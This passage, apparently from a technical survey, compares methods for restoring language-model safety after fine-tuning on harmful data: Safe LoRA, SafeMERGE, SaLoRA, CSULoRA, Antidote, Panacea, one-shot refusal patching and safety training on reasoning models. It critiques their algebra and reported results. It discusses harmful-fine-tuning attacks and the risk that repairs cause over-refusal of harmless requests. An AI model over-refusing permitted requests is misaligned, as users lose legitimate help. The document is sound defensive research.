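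Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, look for those parts by comparing two published versions of the same model. Companies that release open-weight models often publish both a base model, which only continues text, and a chat model, which has learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. For each weight matrix that has an adapter, the provider takes four steps:

1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights: V = W_chat − W_base.
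2. Build from V a square matrix C, which is meant to keep the part of an update that agrees with alignment.
3. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW = BA by C, and measure how much its direction changes with the cosine similarity ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ × ‖CΔW‖).
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the adapter as it is.

Here ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The similarity is 1 when the two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that the updates with low similarity damage safety. The method needs no safety examples or further training.

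They give two formulas for step 2:

exact: Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

fast: C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

The exact version takes about 2.2 seconds to compute, and the fast version, which the main tests use, takes less than 0.01 seconds.

### What the projection does to an update

A projection should keep the part of an update that lies in a chosen subspace and delete the rest. Whether Ĉ deletes anything depends on how many directions V covers. Suppose a layer has only two inputs and two outputs, and alignment changed its weights by V = diag(0.3, 0.1), meaning 0.3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. Then VᵀV = diag(0.09, 0.01), its inverse is diag(11.1, 100), and

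Ĉ = diag(0.3 × 11.1 × 0.3, 0.1 × 100 × 0.1) = diag(1, 1)

If V is square and has an inverse, Ĉ simplifies to VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is the identity matrix, so ĈΔW equals ΔW. A V from an actual model, with 4,096 rows and columns, almost certainly has an inverse, since alignment training changes nearly every weight at least slightly. The "safety subspace" then contains every possible update, so the similarity is always 1 and the provider never edits anything.

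The fast version behaves quite differently. In the same example, ‖V‖ = √(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.316, and

C = diag(0.09/0.316, 0.01/0.316) = diag(0.285, 0.032)

An update keeps 28.5% of its first coordinate and 3.2% of its second. C therefore mostly shrinks the update, and shrinks it most where alignment changed the weights least. It isn't a projection in the strict sense, because applying it twice shrinks the update twice. C also depends on the size of V, so doubling V doubles C even though V and 2V cover the same directions.

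The similarity test also doesn't reliably find the updates that agree least with V. C would shrink an update confined to the second coordinate by 97% but wouldn't change its direction, so its similarity would be 1 and the provider would leave it in place.

One reported result is hard to reconcile with this algebra. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples alone, which raised its harmfulness rating to 4.66 on the scale from 1 to 5. They report a rating of 1.18 with the exact projection. An identity matrix could not have lowered the rating, so they must have computed a different matrix, perhaps because inverting VᵀV numerically magnifies rounding errors.

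Their results with the fast version suggest that shrinking does much of the work. After the same training they replaced the update in every layer, and the model went back almost exactly to where it had started:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness rating | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.058 | 3.0% | 6.31 |
| 100 harmful examples, no defense | 4.66 | 95.8% | 4.54 |
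| 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 3.0% | 6.34 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also returned to roughly its original scores. This is the best possible outcome for a file with nothing worth learning, but a provider could get the same result by deleting the adapter, so it is weak evidence that V identifies safety in particular.

V also includes everything else the chat model learned, such as how to hold a conversation. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, warn that a subspace estimated this way is only a proxy, which may be noisy, incomplete or entangled with learning unrelated to safety. Hsu and colleagues got almost the same ratings when they replaced the base model in step 1 with a chat model whose refusals they had removed by fine-tuning. Either both versions of V capture the same safety directions, or the choice of V matters little. Shrinking the same layers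 by a constant factor would help decide between these explanations. If that protected the model equally well with the same loss of accuracy, V would only be useful for choosing the layers.

### Summarizing dialogues

The main test of task performance used 1,000 SAMSum dialogues with summaries and 100 harmful examples, so 9% of the examples were harmful. Hsu and colleagues scored the summaries of 200 test dialogues with ROUGE-1, on a scale of 0 to 100. They compared Safe LoRA with SafeInstr, which mixes in ordinary safety examples, and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, which ties safety examples to a secret prompt.

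| Training data and defense | Llama-2 ROUGE-1 | Llama-2 harmfulness | Llama-3 ROUGE-1 | Llama-3 harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.00 | 1.06 | 28.66 | 1.10 |
| Harmful mixture, no defense | 50.66 | 2.63 | 49.37 | 1.65 |
| Harmful mixture, SafeInstr | 50.21 | 1.32 | 48.92 | 1.24 |
| Harmful mixture, Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 49.89 | 1.48 | 49.97 | 1.29 |
| Harmful mixture, Safe LoRA | 49.79 | 1.30 | 49.04 | 1.27 |
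| Clean data, no defense | 49.57 | 1.27 | 49.04 | 1.16 |
| Clean data, Safe LoRA | 50.96 | 1.06 | 47.64 | 1.15 |

On Llama-2, Safe LoRA lowered the task score by 0.9 points and the harmfulness rating from 2.63 to 1.30. It kept about 95% of the improvement from fine-tuning on Llama-2 and about 98% on Llama-3.

With clean data, the score fell by 1.4 points on Llama-3 and rose by 1.4 on Llama-2. Neither change means much with 200 summaries and one training run. Another run of the undefended Llama-2 model, apparently with the same settings, scored 46.19 instead of 50.66 and had a harmfulness rating of 1.53 instead of 2.63. The 4.47-point gap between the two undefended scores is larger than any loss of task performance in the table.

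The other two defenses did about as well as Safe LoRA with very little safety data. Hsu and colleagues gave each one ten safety examples, equal to 10% of the 100 harmful ones and less than 1% of the training file. SafeInstr still scored slightly higher than Safe LoRA on Llama-2 summaries, with almost the same harmfulness, and was the safest of the three on Llama-3. Bianchi and colleagues used hundreds of safety examples in their own tests, and a provider could easily add more than ten.

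Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on about 50,000 Alpaca instructions. The attack success rate was 87% without a defense and 7% with Safe LoRA. SafeInstr lowered it only to 80% and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment to 83%, because the ten safety examples they added were far too few for a dataset of that size. Safe LoRA has an advantage here because the provider doesn't have to add more safety examples as the customer's file grows. The test didn't measure task accuracy, only MT-Bench scores, which fell from 6.31 to 5.06 with undefended fine-tuning and recovered to 5.62 with Safe LoRA.

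The loss was larger on Gemma, which Safe LoRA also protected less well. The summary score fell from 49.95 to 46.49, so the customer keeps about 80% of the improvement. The harmfulness rating fell only from 3.80 to 2.21. SafeInstr and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment had higher summary scores, at 50.45 and 49.27, but also higher harmfulness ratings, at 3.39 and 2.82.

Hsu and colleagues also ran Vaccine on the summary task. When they trained one adapter through both safety training and fine-tuning, the ROUGE-1 score was 10.83, below the original model's 34. With separate adapters, the score was 48.53, but the harmfulness rating was 4.46, compared with 2.63 for the undefended model. These results are so much worse than Vaccine's original results that the settings were probably unsuitable.

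### Choosing how many layers to replace

The threshold τ controls how much of the customer's training the provider undoes. Hsu and colleagues put adapters on two matrices in each of Llama-2's 32 layers and count each adapted matrix as a layer, which makes 64. With τ = 0.35 they replaced seven, or about 11%. They chose this setting after varying the threshold on the summary task, where replacing more layers tended to lower the ROUGE-1 score. At 11%, the loss was under two points. (They describe the drop in harmfulness there as more than 2 points on the five-point scale, although the ratings in their main comparison differ by only 1.33.)

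Llama-3 needed more editing, with about 35% of its layers replaced. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to its weaker original alignment. Whatever the cause, a provider needs to test a setting again before using it on a different model.

More harmful data also required more editing. When 10%, 30% and 50% of the data was harmful, they replaced 7, 18 and 34 layers of Llama-2. Harmfulness ratings stayed between 1.2 and 1.3, and ROUGE-1 between 48.9 and 49.7. A provider doesn't know how much of the data is harmful, so these results only apply in practice if a single threshold selects roughly the right number of layers. Replacing more than half the layers barely affected the summaries, perhaps because the task needs only a small part of the update. If so, these results would not carry over to a task that is harder to learn.

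### SafeMERGE: blending in a safe adapter

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test to find unsafe layers but repair them differently. The provider trains a second adapter for the chat model on up to 2,500 safety examples and can reuse it for every customer. For each layer whose similarity is below τ, it computes

ΔW_new = α × ΔW_task + (1 − α) × ΔW_safe

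Suppose the customer's training raised one weight by 0.10, the safety training lowered it by 0.05, and α is 0.8. The merged adapter raises the weight by 0.07. The layer keeps 80% of the customer's update, whereas Safe LoRA kept at most 28.5% in the two-coordinate example.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data from GSM8K and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. In the table, each cell gives task accuracy and then the harmful score on a set of prompts called DirectHarm:

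| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | No defense | SafeInstr | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 22.7% / 5.0 | 27.4% / 27.8 | 26.0% / 7.5 | 26.2% / 10.2 | 27.0% / 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PubMedQA | 55.2% / 5.0 | 72.6% / 12.5 | 71.2% / 12.2 | 71.4% / 10.7 | 72.2% / 8.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 58.4% / 18.2 | 70.1% / 25.3 | 72.7% / 13.7 | 74.4% / 22.3 | 72.9% / 8.2 |
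| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, PubMedQA | 73.6% / 18.2 | 79.6% / 26.0 | 80.0% / 12.5 | 82.8% / 19.5 | 80.3% / 8.5 |

On Llama-2, SafeMERGE lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on both PubMedQA and GSM8K, and Safe LoRA lowered it by 1.2 points on both. On PubMedQA, SafeMERGE kept 98% of the improvement from fine-tuning and Safe LoRA kept 93%. On GSM8K, they kept 91% and 74%, but fine-tuning improved accuracy by only 4.7 points there, and the margin of error for 1,319 independent questions is about 3.4 points. We therefore can't tell from these results which defense keeps more of the improvement on GSM8K.

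Safe LoRA was the most accurate method on Qwen-2, although Djuhera and colleagues claim the highest utility for SafeMERGE. Safe LoRA beat undefended fine-tuning by 4.2 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on PubMedQA. The undefended adapter may have overfitted during six passes over GSM8K, and shrinking it may have undone some of the damage, in which case these gains reflect a weak baseline.

The differences in safety are probably due more to extra safety data than to merging itself. Safe LoRA can only undo parts of the customer's update, so it has no obvious way to make Qwen-2 safer than the original chat model, whose harmful score was 18.2. SafeMERGE blends in new safety training, and the safety-tuned Qwen-2 had a harmful score of 6.8. A fairer comparison would give the chat model that extra training before applying Safe LoRA.

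### Safe LoRA across thresholds

Djuhera and colleagues reran Safe LoRA with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. With Llama-2 on GSM8K, accuracy fell and safety improved as they replaced more layers. They report similar trends on PubMedQA and with three other models, but plot the scores only for Llama-2 on GSM8K. They found that, on average, Safe LoRA retained more accuracy on hard tasks than other defenses did but was less safe. The Safe LoRA results in the table use the settings they judged best.

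SafeMERGE follows the same pattern. Merging only eight layers made the models much safer. A threshold of 1 merges every layer, and Djuhera and colleagues preferred thresholds around 0.7, twice the 0.35 used in the original Safe LoRA summary test. At that setting, they merged 28 of Llama-2's 64 layers and 34 of Qwen-2's 56.

The researchers chose thresholds and weights on the same data they used for the final scores, which probably makes all the tuned defenses look somewhat better than they are. As a check, they retuned SafeMERGE for Llama-3.1 on a fifth of the GSM8K data and tested it on the rest. The best threshold was again about 0.7 and the scores were consistent with the main results, which is reassuring, but the check covered only one model and one task.

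A further set of tests covers three collections of questions about telecommunications, with four models each. Djuhera and colleagues used the same thresholds for Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, so these tests come closer to isolating the effect of the repair. Averages over the 12 combinations are:

| Defense | Accuracy cost | Share of gain retained | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 23.8 |
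| SafeInstr | 0.5 | 97% | 11.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 1.8 | 90% | 14.6 |
| SafeMERGE | 0.2 | 99% | 9.5 |

Safe LoRA was less accurate than undefended fine-tuning in all 12 cases, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. Any one of these differences could be noise, but 12 out of 12 is good evidence of a small real loss. SafeMERGE was less accurate in eight cases, never by more than 0.7 points. SafeInstr came close to it, which again makes mixing in safety examples a hard baseline to beat when the provider uses enough of them. (It used 2,500 and 1,000 on the first two collections, and ten on the third.)

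Selecting layers seems to greatly affect accuracy. Djuhera and colleagues also tested RESTA, in which the provider trains a deliberately harmful adapter and subtracts part of it from the customer's model without selecting layers. With Llama-2 on PubMedQA, RESTA retained only 11% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

Accuracy also depends on how the provider combines the two adapters. When Djuhera and colleagues replaced SafeMERGE's weighted average with TIES, a rule that drops small changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones, Qwen-2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.4% to 56.7%. The model had scored 54.6% before fine-tuning, so it lost nearly all of its accuracy gain.

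### SaLoRA: building the constraint into the adapter

An edit after training may remove something the task depends on, and the model then cannot learn the task another way. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) constrains the adapter before training starts, so it can learn the task in the directions that remain.

The provider runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the chat model and records each layer's outputs. It finds the 32 directions in which these outputs are strongest and stores them as the columns of a matrix U. It then places a fixed matrix after the adapter:

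C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Unlike Safe LoRA's fast version, this is a true projection. Suppose a layer has two outputs and U contains only the first direction. If the adapter would add (0.5, 0.4) to the output, C changes this to (0, 0.4). In a layer with 4,096 outputs, C blocks 32 directions, or 0.8% of them, and leaves the rest untouched.

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA each use a safety subspace, but in opposite ways. Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies along the strongest alignment directions, while SaLoRA prevents the adapter from changing the strongest directions in the model's responses to harmful prompts. The two subspaces come from different measurements, so both methods could in principle work, but neither result confirms the other's account of where safety is located.

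Blocking these directions makes training harder, so Li and colleagues also change how the adapter starts. Instead of setting B to zero, they use matrices A₀ and B₀, built from the main directions of the original weights and filtered for those active on the customer's task. The layer computes

(W − CB₀A₀)x + CBAx

At the start, B = B₀ and A = A₀, so the last two terms cancel and the layer gives its original output Wx. The preparation takes 0.12 hours, while training on Alpaca takes about three hours.

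Li and colleagues trained models on Alpaca, then used a classifier to judge their answers to held-out harmful prompts. With rank-16 adapters, 23.7% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 82.5%, 63.0% and 31.7%, in the same order. The held-out prompts came from the same collection as those used to build U, which may have helped SaLoRA.

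For task accuracy, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a set of commonsense questions and averaged its scores on eight tests. One of the comparison methods, PiSSA, is an undefended adapter that also starts from the main directions of the original weights:

| Adapter rank | Ordinary LoRA | PiSSA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2% / 7.8 | 61.2% / 5.8 | 62.9% / 0.0 |
| 32 | 60.5% / 5.8 | 61.9% / 9.4 | 62.3% / 1.4 |
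| 64 | 62.8% / 8.5 | 65.9% / 10.1 | 65.7% / 0.7 |

Each cell gives average accuracy, then the percentage of unsafe answers. SaLoRA's average accuracy is 1.8 to 3.7 points higher than ordinary LoRA's, but most of that comes from HellaSwag, where it leads by 16 to 23 points. Averages over the other seven tests differ by about 2 points at rank 16 and less than 1 at the higher ranks. SaLoRA scores lower than LoRA on OpenBookQA at all three ranks.

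SaLoRA also changes LoRA's starting point, so comparing it with ordinary LoRA doesn't isolate the safety constraint's effect on accuracy. When Li and colleagues kept the constraint but used the ordinary starting point, average accuracy fell below that of ordinary LoRA. They suggest that the fixed matrix interferes with convergence. SaLoRA's better starting point more than made up for this loss. A provider could use that starting point without the constraint, but that version wasn't tested. The closest comparison is with PiSSA, which SaLoRA beats by 1.7 points at rank 16 and 0.4 at rank 32 but trails by 0.2 at rank 64.

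### Shrinking an update gradually

In CSULoRA, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues return to editing the finished adapter but give up the threshold. They compute V as in Safe LoRA and keep only its strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of its squared size. This avoids the problem of a subspace that contains everything, as long as V is concentrated in relatively few directions. They apply the resulting projections to both the inputs and the outputs of a layer, which splits the update into four blocks. The block that lies inside the subspace on both sides stays as it is. The provider multiplies each of the others by

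1 / (1 + E_b/E_ref)

where E_b is the block's squared size, and E_ref is the squared size of the untouched block plus 5% of the total. Suppose the untouched block has a squared size of 2 and the others have 6, 1 and 1. Then E_ref is 2.5, the largest block keeps 29% of its size, and the two small ones keep 71%.

They trained two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. Task accuracy is the average of four scores on IFEval, a test of whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. Each cell gives this average, then the attack success rate:

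| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% / 2.7% | 76.5% / 2.5% |
| No defense | 83.0% / 60.6% | 84.4% / 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% / 62.1% | 85.1% / 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% / 40.6% | 85.0% / 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% / 1.7% | 85.8% / 1.4% |

On Llama, CSULoRA prevented nearly all the damage to safety but preserved only 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. On Gemma, the model defended with CSULoRA was 1.4 points more accurate than the undefended model. All the results come from a single training run.

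Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on both models with a threshold of 0.5, the default in the released code. On Gemma, it restored safety almost fully with no loss of accuracy, but on Llama it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and provided no protection. They also looked at a threshold of 0.35, but it selected so few layers that the result barely differed from undefended fine-tuning. In their tests, SaLoRA did much worse than it had originally, perhaps partly because they built its constraint from 64 safety examples instead of about 300 and added harmful data to the training file.

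## Authors' own tests of other repairs after fine-tuning

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE use only the weights to determine what to edit. A provider can also run harmful or safe text through the fine-tuned model and use the result to delete, shift or retrain weights.

A defense that acts before or during fine-tuning has to withstand the customer's training, which is harder with more steps or a higher learning rate. A later repair uses only the finished weights, although the customer's training settings still affect how much damage there is to repair.

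Like the adapter edits, these repairs may delete something the task needs, and no further training follows to restore it. This can happen because harmful and useful answers rely on many of the same weights. Instructions for picking a lock, for example, need grammatical English and a sensible order of steps, as many useful answers do.

### Antidote: deleting weights

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, give every weight a score for its importance to harmful text:

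score = |w| × ‖X‖, averaged over about 2,000 harmful examples

Here w is the weight and ‖X‖ is the size of the inputs it multiplies. A weight of 0.02 with inputs of size 50 scores 1.0, and a weight of 0.1 with inputs of size 5 scores 0.5. The provider sets the highest-scoring fraction α of the weights to zero, which takes about two minutes.

The Antidote paper tests its repair on Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on files of 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. The repair lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on SST-2, 4.7 on AG News, 5.8 on GSM8K and 1.4 on AlpacaEval. The losses on AG News and GSM8K are outside the margin of error. Harmful scores were between 74 and 80 before the repair and fell by 10 to 15 points, which on SST-2 reversed roughly half of the increase caused by fine-tuning.

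The next table shows what happens on GSM8K as the customer's learning rate rises. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the harmful score:

| Learning rate | No defense | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 4.3% / 52.8 | 4.0% / 52.3 | 4.1% / 53.5 |
| 0.000001 | 14.0% / 70.3 | 5.7% / 55.0 | 11.2% / 61.8 |
| 0.00001 | 23.1% / 80.1 | 13.6% / 64.4 | 17.5% / 65.6 |
| 0.0001 | 21.9% / 77.8 | 21.9% / 73.2 | 16.1% / 65.3 |
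| 0.001 | 23.3% / 79.8 | 24.7% / 77.3 | 20.4% / 68.8 |

Lisa, which acts during fine-tuning, protects the model at low learning rates, where the model learns little arithmetic. At the highest rate, it doesn't lower accuracy, but it also doesn't lower the harmful score enough to be useful. With Antidote, the harmful score stays between 62 and 69 at every rate where the model learns anything, so this repair is much less sensitive to the customer's settings. But it also lowers accuracy at every rate. Huang and colleagues report an average loss of 0.38 points, but the accuracies in their table give 3.46. When they varied the number of training passes instead, the loss ranged from 5.8 to 10.7 points.

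On clean SST-2 data, Antidote lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 93.6%, just outside the margin of error. It did not reduce the harmful score, which went from 52.3 to 52.9. A provider could spare customers with clean data this loss of accuracy by testing each fine-tuned model first and repairing only the unsafe ones.

Deleting more weights eventually costs far more accuracy than it gains in safety. On SST-2, raising α from 1% to 10% lowered the harmful score from 73.6 to 64.6 and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.4%. Going from 15% to 25% lowered the harmful score by only 1.9 more points, but accuracy fell from 91.1% to 80.1%. (The main SST-2 results match the 10% setting, although the stated default is 20%.)

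The score also isolates harmful behavior poorly. When Huang and colleagues computed it from the customer's harmless examples instead of harmful ones, the average harmful score after pruning rose only from 67.4 to 68.5. Many of the weights that score highest on harmful text probably also score highly on the task, which would explain the lost accuracy.

### Panacea: adding a calculated shift

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first added random noise to the weights of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, at intensities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. More noise lowered both the harmful score and accuracy on GSM8K. They plot these results and print only one accuracy, 0.7% at the highest intensity, compared with about 16% without noise. The low harmful score at that intensity mostly reflects a model that no longer works, as with the strongest noise in the Vaccine tests.

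Their own method chooses the direction of the shift. Let h(w) again be the loss on harmful answers, as in Booster, and g(w) the loss on the customer's data. The provider looks for weights w and a shift ε that maximize

λ × [h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

As with Vaccine's shifts, the best ε is approximately a step of length ρ along the gradient, here ρ × ∇h/‖∇h‖. The provider recalculates ε at every step of fine-tuning and adds the last version to the finished weights. Because this changes the customer's training run, Panacea is not purely a repair. Fine-tuning takes 0.42 hours instead of 0.17.

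Random noise works badly because it can suppress harmful answers only when it is large enough to disrupt everything else. A small shift ε in the weights changes the harmful loss by about ε · ∇h, which equals ρ‖∇h‖ for the calculated shift. A random shift of the same length in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so its effect is typically smaller by a factor of √d, or about 5,000 for the 25 million adapter weights in these tests.

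Wang and colleagues also multiplied the finished shift by different amounts before adding it. These are the results on GSM8K with 10% harmful data:

| Size of shift | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.1 × default | 42.5 | 16.0% |
| 0.5 × default | 32.9 | 17.8% |
| Default | 20.1 | 16.7% |
| 1.5 × default | 12.9 | 16.8% |
| 2 × default | 8.3 | 15.1% |
| 5 × default | 2.1 | 6.3% |

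Up to twice the default size, the differences in accuracy are within the margin of error of about 3 points, while the harmful score falls by four-fifths. At five times the default, accuracy falls by almost ten points from an undefended score of 16.2%, and the model loses most of what it learned, though Wang and colleagues call the effect slight.

The other tasks show small losses on classification. Each cell gives accuracy, then the harmful score:

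| Task | No defense | Panacea before the shift | Panacea after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.2% / 45.8 | 16.0% / 44.3 | 16.7% / 20.1 |
| SST-2 | 94.0% / 55.5 | 94.3% / 56.1 | 92.8% / 32.2 |
| AG News | 83.5% / 54.3 | 83.8% / 54.8 | 81.1% / 44.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 46.2% / 23.1 | 44.2% / 23.0 | 48.1% / 18.7 |

Adding the shift accounts for nearly all of the protection and for the losses of 1.5 points on SST-2 and 2.7 on AG News. The AlpacaEval test had only 105 questions, so the apparent improvement is within the margin of error. Accuracy on clean GSM8K data fell from 16.4% to 15.0%, which is also within the margin of error.

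Results vary more for models that their developers had already aligned, the kind most customers would use. On GSM8K, Panacea lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20.0% to 17.2% and its harmful score from 47.2 to 35.7. It raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-It from 77.0% to 80.3% and lowered its harmful score from 54.4 to 15.6.

Wang and colleagues also tried training the model to have a high harmful loss, without a separate shift, by maximizing λh(w) − g(w). The best harmful score was 39.1. Larger values of λ produced models that gave no meaningful answers to harmful prompts and scored 11.0% or less on GSM8K. The harmful loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it, whereas the shift has a fixed length.

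### One-shot patching: retraining on a single example

In the smallest repair in these tests, from *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) train the fine-tuned model for ten updates, all on one harmful question paired with a refusal. From 256 candidates, they choose the example that best keeps the model close to the original aligned model on harmful prompts and close to the fine-tuned one on task prompts. They chose "How can I bypass system security checks?", answered with a refusal of one or two sentences.

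For the next table, each file contained 100 harmful examples along with the task data. Each cell gives the task score, then the attack success rate. Here a classifier, instead of a search for stock phrases, decides whether an attack succeeded.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQL | 26.4 / 1.5% | 97.3 / 96.7% | 97.1 / 0.0% |
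| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 76.7 / 1.5% | 84.7 / 93.6% | 84.7 / 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, SQL | 12.8 / 23.6% | 85.3 / 98.2% | 85.3 / 17.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 28.5 / 23.6% | 51.2 / 97.0% | 51.1 / 17.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SQL | 78.3 / 12.1% | 99.1 / 99.4% | 99.1 / 10.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70.6 / 12.1% | 80.3 / 96.4% | 80.2 / 10.0% |

The repair never lowered a task score by more than 0.2 points in these tests, and dialogue summarization scores fell by at most 0.1. The Mistral result on GSM8K is the most informative because fine-tuning had raised the score by 22.7 points, and the model kept 22.6 of them after the repair. The repair worked about as well with 1,000 harmful examples as with 100. After GPT-4.1 was trained on SQL, a repair with ten examples, OpenAI's minimum, lowered its attack success rate from 12.4% to zero and its SQL score from 100.0 to 99.8.

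Zhang and colleagues think one example suffices because training on different refusals moves the weights in much the same directions. They computed the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) for a safety example and split it into its main components. The 20 largest held between 86% and 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. The overlap between the directions in the gradient from one example and those from the whole safety set was between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also report that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training, so a step along them undoes the damage.

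The overlap is better evidence than the small number of components. Each token can add only one direction to a weight matrix's gradient, so a 50-token text can't produce more than 50 directions, whatever its content. A comparison with short harmless examples would show whether safety is unusual in this respect.

They also derive a limit on how long the repair takes. The number of steps grows with

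r × (ℓ/μ) × log(initial excess loss / target excess loss)

where r is the effective number of directions in which the loss curves, ℓ bounds how sharply it curves, and μ measures how steep the slope remains away from the minimum. The number of weights doesn't appear. This agrees with their tests, in which Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the proof assumes that r is small, so it can't explain why safety should need so few directions.

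The repair may also do little damage because it takes so few updates. Ten passes over one example take ten updates, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for 20 passes in batches of ten takes 2,000. The repair's updates also get smaller as the model becomes more likely to refuse.

In tests with SQL data, adding more safety examples to the repair improved safety only slightly, and the task score began to drop noticeably. By contrast, mixing hundreds of safety examples into the original fine-tuning can lower accuracy very little, because every pass also trains the model on the task. The loss in a later repair does not include task performance.

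The choice of example matters too. For a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, two general refusals brought the rate to zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

The main gap in this evidence is the lack of a test for over-refusal. All three models in the table had lower attack success rates after the repair than before fine-tuning, so they may refuse more than they originally did. Zhang and colleagues saw over-refusal in a variant that adds the main safety directions to the weights without retraining. At strengths below 0.8, attacks still succeeded fairly often. Above 1.2, the model rejected harmless requests and its task score fell quickly. The researchers recommend a narrow range of 1.0 to 1.2. Running XSTest on the ten-update version would show whether it also over-refuses.

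### Safety training after reasoning training

The losses are much larger when developers teach a model a demanding skill and then put it through full safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety Tax* with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They took s1.1-32B, which had learned to reason from worked examples, and trained all its weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

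They used two kinds of safety data. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same one-sentence thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the examples contain long reasoning about the request before the refusal. They measured accuracy on three tests, AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (advanced mathematics).

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
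|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4 |
| SafeChain added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8 |
| DirectRefusal added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8 |

SafeChain lowers average accuracy by 7.1 points and keeps 69% of the improvement from reasoning training. DirectRefusal makes the model far safer but lowers average accuracy by 30.9 points, which leaves the model worse on all three tests than it was before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning accuracy the safety tax.

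The DirectRefusal losses are far too large to be noise. The SafeChain losses are less certain because AIME24 has only 30 problems and the 7-point drop on GPQA is within the margin of error for its 198 questions. The drop on MATH500 is just outside its margin of error.

Results on GPQA were similar for two other 32B reasoning models. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points for both, and their harmful scores fell to 6.3 and 1.2. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of one of them, LIMO, by 8 points, while its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5. For the other, a DeepSeek model, SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 1 point. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar text does less damage. SafeChain reduced this model's harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1, a smaller drop than with DirectRefusal.

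### Why the loss is larger than on SST-2

A film-review classifier has to produce only one word, while a reasoning model may need to get a hundred steps right. Suppose safety training raises the chance of an error at each step from 0.1% to 1% (these numbers are invented). Accuracy on one-step answers would fall from 99.9% to 99.0%, which most tests would miss. Accuracy on hundred-step answers would fall from 90% to 37% if no later step corrects a mistake.

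Reasoning is also harder to learn than sentiment classification. Fine-tuning on SST-2 probably teaches mostly the answer format, and a model that has lost some ability can still output "positive" or "negative". DirectRefusal may damage reasoning in particular because it trains the model to reason in one short sentence, the opposite of what reasoning training taught it.

Finally, the intervention is much bigger, with 5,000 refusals (five passes over 1,000 examples) compared with ten in one-shot patching. The Mistral result suggests that a small repair can preserve accuracy on multi-step arithmetic. But Mistral's solutions are much shorter than a reasoning model's, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test reasoning models.

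### Attempts to reduce the safety tax

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, follow up the idea that familiar text does less damage. Before safety training, they ask the model to restate each thought and answer in its own words. If a rewrite runs too long or comments on the instructions, they use the original text instead.

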